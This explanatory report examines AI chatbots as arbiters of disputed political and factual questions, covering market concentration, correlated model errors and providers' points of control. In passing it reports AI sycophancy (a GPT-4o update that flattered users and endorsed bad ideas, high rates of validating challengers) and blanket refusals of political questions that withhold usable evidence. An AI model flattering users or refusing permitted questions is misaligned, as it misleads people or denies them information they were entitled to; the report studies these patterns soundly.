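# When a few AI companies' models settle disputed questions of fact and politics

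## What does it mean for an AI model to settle a disputed question?

Truth arbitration is giving an answer that many people treat as settling a dispute, whether or not the answerer has any right to settle it. Courts, encyclopedias, newspapers and fact-checkers do this, and now AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok do too. People ask them who won an election or whether a war amounts to genocide, and some look no further. A provider is a company that trains the model behind a chatbot and controls how it answers the public.

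Every society has some way of deciding which claims count as knowledge. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, describes a shift from credentialed experts to open communities that negotiate in public, such as Wikipedia, and now to AI systems that write the claims and pick the supporting sources themselves.

Truth arbitration is defined by how people receive an answer, whether or not it is correct. Epistemic authority, a related idea in philosophy, requires more. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) uses the philosopher Jäger's definition, under which a source is an authority for a person only if she rightly believes that it can and will help her to know things in some field, and only if it can do so because it is much better placed to know than she is. For a source to be an arbiter of truth, enough people must hold that belief, but they need not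 be right. It is uncertain how many people believe this about chatbots, but the number is not trivial. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*, cites a Pew survey in which 10% of Americans already treated them as such an oracle. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whose speech the article covers, expects a much wider shift in about a decade.

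### How a chatbot comes to answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a 2025 test of seven chatbots on political quizzes, reports an extreme case. Researchers asked Arya, the chatbot of the conservative social network Gab, each question three times, and its replies varied on 42.5% of the questions.

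The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a computer works through trillions of words and adjusts the numbers inside the function until its predictions fit the text. OpenAI says its material comes from the public internet, partner organisations, and the company's own users, trainers and researchers. The result is a dense set of statistical relationships among words. The model does not store data like a database, as OpenAI puts it, so there is no entry for "winner of the 2020 election" that an engineer could look up and correct.

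After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the provider therefore trains it further to give answers that fit what OpenAI calls human values and preferences. Human raters typically compare answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. How readily a model takes sides depends largely on this stage. Providers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the company's own document of this kind, the Model Spec.

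A model's training stops at some date, but users ask about more recent events, so current chatbots search the web and have the model write an answer from the pages they find. This fixes many errors but introduces others. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation which found, shortly before the 2026 US midterms, that an obscure one-person website had become a key source for chatbots' answers about the election. The site's owner meant no harm, and its pages happened to be easy for machines to read, but some of its errors appeared in the answers. ChatGPT cited the site far less after the Post raised the matter, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it less after the story ran, while Anthropic's model cited it more.

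The provider can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, and the user can add instructions too, such as to argue like a libertarian. A user who types only the question gets the default, which is how the model answers when nobody has told it what viewpoint or style to take. OpenAI says it aims for ChatGPT to be "objective by default, with the user in control" (*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, 2025). In public disputes the default matters most, because it reaches everyone who does not think to ask for something else.

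### Four kinds of disputed question

In this report, a question is disputed when sizeable groups of the public disagree about it. Disputed questions differ in what it would take to settle them.

| Kind | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact, politically disputed | Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | The certified counts and court rulings already have |
| Open empirical question | Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Better evidence |
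| Question of definition | Is a particular conflict a genocide? | Agreement on the word, then evidence that it applies |
| Question of value | Should abortion be legal? | No evidence on its own |

Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and those who deny it mostly reject the institutions that say so, which turns the dispute into one about sources. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes the fight over which outlets Wikipedia should treat as reliable as a struggle over "the terms of truth" for everything downstream, including chatbots. On the minimum wage, by contrast, economists disagree with each other. Their estimates depend on the size of the increase, local wages and which places they compare, and an answer that hides this is wrong even if its conclusion later holds up.

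Two people can agree on the facts of every death and still disagree about whether the killings were genocide. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Many people use the term more loosely, and even those who accept the Convention's definition may disagree about what the leaders intended. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model gives only one of a term's several legitimate readings. The paper treats fixing the meaning of a contested word as an exercise of power, because it favours one reading and sidelines the others, but it also grants that a model must often pick a reading to be of any use.

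Facts also matter to the abortion debate, such as how bans affect women's health. But someone who knew all of these facts would still have to weigh the moral status of the fetus against a woman's control over her own body.

People also disagree about how to sort questions. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a deceptive-practices claim because their chatbots had allegedly placed Donald Trump last when asked to rank the past five presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* recounts that Bailey called the answers "factually inaccurate" and treated the request as a plain matter of history. But any such ranking requires deciding what counts as antisemitism and how to weigh words against policies. The opposite mistake is to present the 2020 election result as a matter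 of opinion. Answering a question means placing it in one of the four rows, and in some disputes the two sides mainly disagree about that placement.

### What a model can reply

Suppose a user asks whether raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour would cost jobs. The model might give a verdict, an answer that says a claim is true or false or that one side is right: "Yes. A rise of that size would cost some jobs, mainly in low-wage states." A user who trusts the model may accept this and look no further. Others may object. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put 210 questions on subjects from health to politics to 14 models, then objected to the answers in terms that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened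 it in 18% of cases, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in only 1.5%. They validated the user in 85% of replies. The share of replies that abandoned the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Many of the original answers were presumably right, in which case the models should have kept them. But the figures suggest that a user who challenges a leading model will usually get the same answer again, politely worded.

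The model could instead survey the views: "Economists disagree. Some studies find clear job losses, others little or no effect." That is a fair reply to this question, but it still affects the dispute. It tells the user that the matter is open, which helps whichever side gains from doubt, and someone has to choose which views to list. The summary can also mislead. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, distinguish three ways this can happen: misstating the content, steering the reader through loaded or selective phrasing, and conveying more certainty than the evidence allows. They had three models report German parties' positions from supplied passages. The models passed 97% of the checks on average when the passage was clear, and 80% when passages contradicted each other. The lower score matters more here because disputed questions normally involve conflicting evidence.

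A third reply attributes the claim: "The Congressional Budget Office has projected that a $15 minimum would reduce employment." That sentence can be accurate, but a model could just as accurately cite one of the studies that found no measurable job loss and leave the opposite impression. The sources a model cites also don't always explain its answer. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often barely relevant ones, and still came out left of centre on both political quizzes.

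Last, the model can refuse by saying, "I don't take positions on political questions." The user keeps whatever belief she had, or asks someone else. On the minimum wage, a bare refusal also withholds evidence she could have used. In the Brookings test, Gemini refused throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, which had usually answered but always added context about the debate. Most of the other chatbots refused at first but answered after one or two further prompts. The test gave 2025 models forced-choice quizzes, and few real users ask questions that way. A Washington Post analysis from June 2026, summarised in Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), also found differences between providers. Gemini overwhelmingly offered both sides, while ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments.

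A page of search results also shapes a dispute, because few people read past the top links, so the difference between it and an AI model's answer is one of degree. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, contrasts a ranked list, which leaves readers to compare the sources, with a single synthesis in which the comparison is already done. Brookings cites research showing that people click on links less often when a search returns an AI summary.

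### Deciding, selecting and advising

In law, an arbitrator is someone the parties have accepted and whose decision binds them. A chatbot's answer binds nobody, so the word "arbitration" needs some care here. It combines three powers that are better considered separately.

A court can make binding decisions. The loser must comply even if the judgment doesn't persuade him, and in return he gets reasons, a named judge and usually an appeal. AI models have no such power, but institutions that do can rely on a model's answers when they decide. In 2023, a new law required an Iowa school district to remove library books that depict "sex acts", and the district used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. Judges have asked models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who collect these cases, object that this practice shifts authority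 to the models' designers and deployers, away from people who must justify their interpretations.

Editors and the designers of search engines and social media feeds have a different power, which is to select what an audience sees. When an editor leaves a story off the front page, fewer people hear of it, though the editor hasn't forbidden anyone to believe it. Chatbots also select what people see when they pick sources and facts for an answer, which is why Peters and colleagues call them "epistemic gatekeepers".

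A model can also advise one person in private, as a doctor or a well-read friend does, and the listener is free to ignore the advice. *AI's Political Architecture* opens with investor Mark Cuban's prediction that every voter will ask ChatGPT whom to vote for and why. According to a study that Peters and colleagues cite, up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 British general election. On some subjects, models often refer people elsewhere. Alnasser and colleagues found that challenged models pointed to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies on health advice and 49% on legal advice, but in 6% on questions of fact.

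A model advises millions of people under one default, while a friend advises only a few. Together, the model's private conversations can reach as many people as a newspaper's front page, but opponents don't see the answer and so can't reply to it. Truth arbitration by AI is mostly this combination of selecting and advising. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that people tend to take a model's polished paragraph as *the* answer, and tentatively suggest that they tend to take a friend's opinion as material for their own thinking.

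### "Arbiter of truth", from Facebook to Grok

The phrase "arbiters of truth" entered the technology debate as a disclaimer. In November 2016, days after Trump's first election victory, critics accused Facebook of having spread hoaxes that helped him. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, replied in a post that "identifying the 'truth' is complicated" and that Facebook must be "extremely cautious about becoming arbiters of truth ourselves". TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Facebook Must Improve News Feed* reprints the post in full. In a later post, which PBS reported, he said he would rather rely on "our community and trusted third parties". Fortune (2016) doubted that users would flag fake articles that confirmed what they already believed. A deeper difficulty was that Facebook already ranked what each user saw in the feed, so it had the power to select what people read even if it declined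 to judge what was true.

Zuckerberg repeated the point in May 2020, after Twitter attached fact-checking labels to Trump's posts. He told Fox News that Facebook "shouldn't be the arbiter of truth of everything that people say online", and that private companies probably shouldn't be either. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, replied that his company would keep pointing out incorrect or disputed information, as Fortune (2020) reported.

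Both men were talking about other people's speech, but a provider's own model composes the answer. A provider that wants to stay out of a dispute can at most choose the survey or the refusal. Some providers have instead advertised truth as the product. In 2023 Elon Musk announced a chatbot named TruthGPT, which led a writer in the magazine Nautilus to ask whether chatbots should have "a monopoly on truth". His company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, CJR reported. On Musk's platform X, users began settling arguments by tagging the chatbot under each other's posts, and the newsletter essay *@Grok is this true?* described it as "increasingly, an arbiter of truth". Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe models as "arbiters of meaning".

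In July 2025 a user on X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings, the version he released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates" instead.

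## How concentrated are the answers?

xAI's overnight change to Grok's answer about threats to Western civilization affected only people who ask Grok. Grok's website drew about 2% of visits to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026, not counting its use on X, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The same edit to ChatGPT would have reached far more people. People can also get the same answer from several companies if those companies' models have learned the same things and make the same mistakes. Measuring concentration therefore requires looking at both how users divide among companies and how similar the models' answers are.

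### Shares by company

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) measures an assistant's market share by how many different people used its app or website. By that measure, ChatGPT fell below half of the market for the first time in March 2026. At the end of May it held 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI each held less than 5%.

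Economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. For May 2026, the three largest assistants contribute 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 3,026. The remaining 15.6% adds almost nothing if many tiny assistants split it, and about 75 points if a few assistants just under the 5% ceiling hold nearly all of it. The index is therefore between about 3,030 and 3,100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

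The agencies chose that threshold for judging mergers, and it has no special meaning for public debate. The index is more useful here when divided by 10,000, which gives the probability that two users picked at random rely on the same company's assistant. In May 2026 that probability was about 30%.

More recent figures count website visits instead of people, which gives heavy users more weight. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* puts ChatGPT's share of visits to AI sites at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026. The decline has since stopped. Momentic, a marketing firm that uses Similarweb data, puts ChatGPT at 56.6% of visits to seven large assistants in October 2026, Gemini at 24.7% and Claude at 11.7%. The index, calculated from Momentic's monthly figures, fell from about 6,350 in May 2025 to 3,840 in April 2026, then rose slightly to 3,970 by October.

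EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers combined website and app sessions for six chatbots in September 2026. At that share, the index exceeds 6,500 however the other five divide the rest.

| What is counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using the app or website (Tech Newsday) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030–3,100 |
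| Website visits, worldwide (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,970 |
| Website visits, US (Momentic) | October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 4,460 |
| Sessions on websites and apps (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | over 81% | – | – | over 6,500 |

These figures can all be roughly right. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. The two audiences are similar in size, but many people may open Gemini only occasionally. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that in November 2025 ChatGPT's users averaged 17 minutes a day in its app and Gemini's about 11. The number of users better indicates how many people could see a changed answer at least once,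 while the number of sessions is probably closer to the number of answers given.

Political disputes are also mostly national, and the assistants' shares vary by country. On Momentic's figures for September, the index is about 5,030 in the United Kingdom, where ChatGPT had 68% of visits, and 3,960 in Italy, where Gemini was slightly ahead. DeepSeek had 32% in Russia and 73% in China, but the seven assistants counted don't include domestic rivals such as Doubao, which are larger in China.

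### What the index leaves out

Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini can notice when their answers to the same question differ, but the index counts that person as two people who use one assistant each. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* compares the way consumers switch between assistants to their habits with streaming services, and Epoch AI's poll of US registered voters suggests some overlap. About 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. Those shares add up to 59%, but only 54% of women and 60% of men had used any AI tool, so some voters must have used both. Probably many did, since others used only Copilot or Meta AI. But few of them may ask both assistants the same question.

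Users' ability to leave also limits what a provider can do. Tech Newsday reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose measurably after OpenAI announced a partnership with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. That deal was in the news, but a user who gets a slightly different answer about the minimum wage has no earlier answer to compare it with, and so no reason to leave.

AI answers also reach people who never open a chatbot. Google puts AI Overviews above its search results and offers a conversational AI Mode. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described the two as "one seamless search experience". EMARKETER lists Gemini in Gmail, Android and Chrome, Copilot in Windows, and Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Meta has claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant. Epoch AI doubts the number, partly because some of those people may have triggered the assistant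 by accident.

If these placements doubled Google's audience in the May 2026 figures and left the others unchanged, Google would overtake OpenAI as the public's main source of AI answers, with about 43% of users against 36%. The index would rise only slightly, to about 3,300.

Other companies can pay to use the same models in their own apps through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API traffic rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) puts the API business at about 45% of Anthropic's revenue. Much API traffic is presumably programming and office work, which has little to do with public disputes. But some of it comes from chatbots under other brands,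 which market shares count as rivals of the company whose model they run. Microsoft, for example, built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the same error could appear in both Copilot and ChatGPT.

### How far people rely on chatbots for news

A chatbot with a billion users may not be a news source for all of them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter based on an international survey, reports that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source.

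People come closest to using chatbots as arbiters of truth when they ask whether a news source is reliable. Of those who used chatbots for news, 33% did this, or about 3% of all respondents. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score badly on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where fewer people trust the news. So people may be more willing to let a chatbot make this judgement where they trust the press less.

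The users also differ from the public as a whole. In the youngest age group, 17% got news from chatbots, compared with 5% in the oldest. The figure was about 15% among people at either political extreme, which the Reuters Institute attributes to their greater interest in news. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from AI, compared with 17% of everyone else. That doesn't show that using a chatbot builds trust, since people who distrust chatbots have little reason to start using them.

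The survey also found that 4% of all respondents in the 27 markets where researchers asked say they always or often click through from an AI answer to the original news source, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. Only 9% of these respondents used chatbots for news, so a little under half of those users say they regularly click through. People may overstate such habits, but chatbot users were also more likely than search or social media users to say they clicked to verify the news.

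The 10% figure probably underestimates how many people take disputed questions to AI. It covers news from standalone chatbots but not from summaries in search results, and people may not think of a question about vaccine safety or the minimum wage as news. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information.

### When models make the same mistakes

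Suppose a user doubts an answer from ChatGPT and asks Gemini the same question. If each model is wrong on 10% of such questions and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If they always fail on the same questions, both will be wrong on 10%, and asking Gemini won't improve the user's chance of finding the right answer.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan developed the theory of this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in a 2021 paper about decision-makers who all use the same scoring rule. According to a summary of the result in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), each decision-maker may do best by adopting the shared rule, but they then make the same mistakes, and society can end up worse off than with noisier evaluators who judge independently. The public could be in a similar position if everyone sensibly picks the most accurate chatbot,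 though the shared errors may not outweigh the better accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues distinguish two reasons models fail together. Some errors come from chance in the training procedure, and training another model on the same data can avoid them. Others come from gaps in the data, and every model trained on that data is likely to share them. In their example, a shared training sample happens to contain nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, so every model may reject that group's members, however accurate it is overall. Their proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, but chatbots have a similar weakness because their makers all draw on the public web. Before the 2026 midterms, several companies' chatbots drew on the same obscure website for their election answers.

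Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On another set, mostly with ten options per question, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

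Models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. If one company had built on the other's model without disclosing it, a table of market shares would not show it.

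Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had chosen the same wrong answer. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A user who asks Gemini whether ChatGPT's answer is true runs the same risk.

They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared error probably explains only part of the gap.

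### How many independent opinions?

Forecasts are a little closer to public controversy than exam questions are, since many concern politics and the economy and nobody knows the answer at the time. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The events had already been decided, but the models had to give probabilities without being told the outcomes. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each probability to get the error, then compared the errors across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

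Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro dropped the questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. The mean correlation stayed at 0.78.

A standard formula turns such a correlation into a number of independent sources. Averaging n independent estimates, each with error variance s², reduces the variance to s²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger, s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to s²/m and solving for m gives the number of independent sources that would do equally well:

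m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For three models with r = 0.77, m is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind would barely raise m, which cannot exceed 1/r, or 1.3 here. Spiro cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters would count as about 2.1 independent sources.

The calculation assumes that the sources are equally accurate. It also ignores any bias they share, because adding the same amount to every error does not change the correlation. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

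The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of monoculture than it looks. Every forecaster's error depends partly on the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction. If two people independently pick probabilities between 0 and 1 completely at random, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75 on questions where half the events happen. The 1.2 still correctly describes how little averaging would reduce the models' errors, but it can't show that the models learned the same mistakes. The human range isn't a fair comparison either, because it comes from other studies. A better test would compute the same error correlations for individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions. The models' common lean towards "yes" is a more direct sign of a shared habit.

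Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts shifted towards the models' answers, but also towards what eventually happened. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy the models.

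The models may instead have picked up human misjudgements from their training text. Before ChatGPT existed, the community already tended to err on the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87, though that figure is based on only five subject areas.

### How much agreement should we expect?

The exam results have a baseline problem too. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that models may fail on the same questions just because those questions are harder. Garg and Raghavan had both helped build the case for monoculture, Garg as a co-author of the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan in the 2021 paper with Kleinberg.

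A reanalysis of the same two collections of exam answers used a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The reanalysis applied this method to each answer option separately, so a wrong option that every test-taker tends to choose also counts as a feature of the question. Accounting for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement and changed some correlations from strongly positive to slightly negative.

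This doesn't settle the matter, because the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the method attributes the errors to the questions. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data. These models seemed unrelated when analysed on their own, but a correlation among them emerged as the researchers added other companies' models. A market in which all models were alike could therefore pass the test. The researchers also prove that a baseline with enough parameters can account for any pattern of agreement.

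The right baseline depends on the purpose. A user who wants a second opinion gains nothing from a model that repeats the first one's error, whether the cause is a hard question or shared training data, so the unadjusted 60% is the relevant figure for her. A government deciding whether to encourage more providers needs to know the cause, because a new company's model would probably also get a hard question wrong but might avoid an error that comes from the incumbents' training data.

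All these measurements also involve models that providers have since replaced, several times in the case of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. If that pattern still holds, the errors of today's models may be more alike than those of the older ones. This is an extrapolation, and web search complicates it, because chatbots that find the same pages may share new errors even as they lose old ones.

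Questions of definition and value may not have correct answers, unlike exam questions and resolved forecasts. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' responses were much more alike than different people's on creative tasks, which also have no correct answers. But chatbots differ on politics. Gemini mostly presents both sides, while ChatGPT more often argues for one, and Grok and Perplexity sometimes reach different verdicts on the same posts. This is probably because models get much of their factual knowledge from similar text, while each company decides how its model should handle political disputes.

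## How does a company determine what its model says on disputed matters?

A provider can influence how its model handles a dispute at several points. In a 2026 commentary in the Taipei Times, Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, lists five: training data, ratings, web search, system prompts and filters that check finished answers. Model rules, the documents in which providers set out how their models should behave, are a sixth, though they mostly take effect through the ratings.

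| Point of control | Who acts | How soon answers usually change | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Engineers who collect and filter it | Months, with a new model | Broad descriptions of the sources |
| Ratings | Human raters, grading models and the staff who instruct them | Weeks or months | Occasional examples |
| Model rules | A small group of staff | After further training | The full text, at some companies |
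| System prompt | Anyone with permission to edit it | Minutes | The text at Anthropic and xAI, little elsewhere |
| Web sources | Search engineers and website owners | Hours or days | The links in an answer, but not the ranking |
| Filters | Safety staff | Hours or days | A refusal, but not its cause |

### From training text to filters

Engineers decide what training text to collect, what to throw out and how much weight to give the rest. A model will readily produce an opinion that appears a million times in that text, but may never produce one that the engineers filtered out. These decisions affect the model for as long as it is used, but changing them takes too long to correct an embarrassing answer from the day before. According to Faddoul, Elon Musk launched the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025 to provide training data for Grok, which lets xAI train its next model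 on an earlier model's account of a dispute. Outsiders would struggle to trace the effect, because the companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish full lists of their training text.

Next, the model is trained on human ratings of answers. Raters can't judge every possible answer, so providers usually train a second model to predict which answers the raters would prefer, and the chatbot learns from its scores. One sentence in the raters' instructions can therefore affect answers to questions that no rater saw. Faddoul writes that after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Apple changed its training instructions so that its AI would avoid calling Trump's MAGA supporters "radical" or "extreme". Anthropic rewards Claude for showing chosen traits, one of which, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as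 being a conservative nor liberal".

Rewards can also make a model less accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users often like answers that agree with them.

A company's written rules for its model take effect through the same kind of training. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to produce training material and rank answers, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). For example, a grading model might read two answers to a question about immigration and pick the one that better fits the constitution. Training then makes such answers more likely. Adding a sentence to the constitution doesn't affect a model's answers until the company trains the model on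 it.

Even then, the model may not follow the company's rules. When OpenAI tested its models against its rules, the Model Spec, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those scores cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't show how often the models break the rules on politics. OpenAI has a separate test for that, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics.

The system prompt works much faster, because the model processes it anew in every conversation. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that editing the prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update. Anthropic puts political instructions in Claude's prompt as well as in its training, and has said that they can make a "substantial difference". The company publishes the prompts for its own apps, so Faddoul's statement that the prompts of ChatGPT,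 Claude and Gemini are secret is wrong about Claude. But other companies that build apps on the same model write their own instructions, which their users may never see.

For answers that rely on web search, the provider also chooses where to search and how to rank the results. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering developers versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A curated index probably keeps out a lot of nonsense, but it also gives whoever compiles it some influence over which side of a medical dispute the model finds. Website owners have some influence too, as when several chatbots cited the obscure election site before the 2026 midterms.

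Filters are separate programs that screen the user's message before it reaches the model, and the model's answer before it reaches the user. Companies have good reason to block instructions for building bombs, but the same programs can enforce political censorship. Faddoul gives the example of Chinese chatbots, whose filters remove all references to the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Outside researchers can see a model's answers but usually have to guess whether training or a filter produced them. Gemini, for example, refused to take Brookings's political quizzes, saying that an AI has no political beliefs, and either method could have produced that reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes picked an answer but called its choice arbitrary. Brookings concluded from the change between Claude versions that Anthropic "may have added" safeguards.

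### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI has the most explicit public rules on disputed questions. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

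Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If ChatGPT remembers that one user is a conservative and another a socialist, both should get the same answer about the minimum wage unless they ask for something else. That may be hard, because the model has to ignore a user's politics while adapting to her tastes and circumstances. The revision also asks it to use past chats and memories to work out what people want, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

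The meaning of objectivity depends on the question. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should answer factual questions from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For a settled fact such as the shape of the Earth, the model should therefore say which answer is correct. It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not try to persuade the user or condemn the theory wholesale.

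On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It also shouldn't stay neutral on questions where no reasonable opposing view exists, such as OpenAI's example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

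Open empirical questions fall under a broader rule for topics with several perspectives. The model should give the strongest arguments for each significant view and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". On the minimum wage, that would produce a survey weighted by the research. But acceptance and evidence can conflict, and the rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Millions of Americans accept, without good evidence, that Trump won in 2020. The rule for factual questions presumably takes priority in that case. According to Releasebot, OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. That clarification is directly relevant when a user asks *how* the Democrats stole the election.

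OpenAI's rules have no separate category for questions of definition. The model should say that genocide is wrong. If asked whether a particular war is a genocide, it could treat the question as factual and give a conclusion, or treat it as moral and withhold one, and the rules would support either reply.

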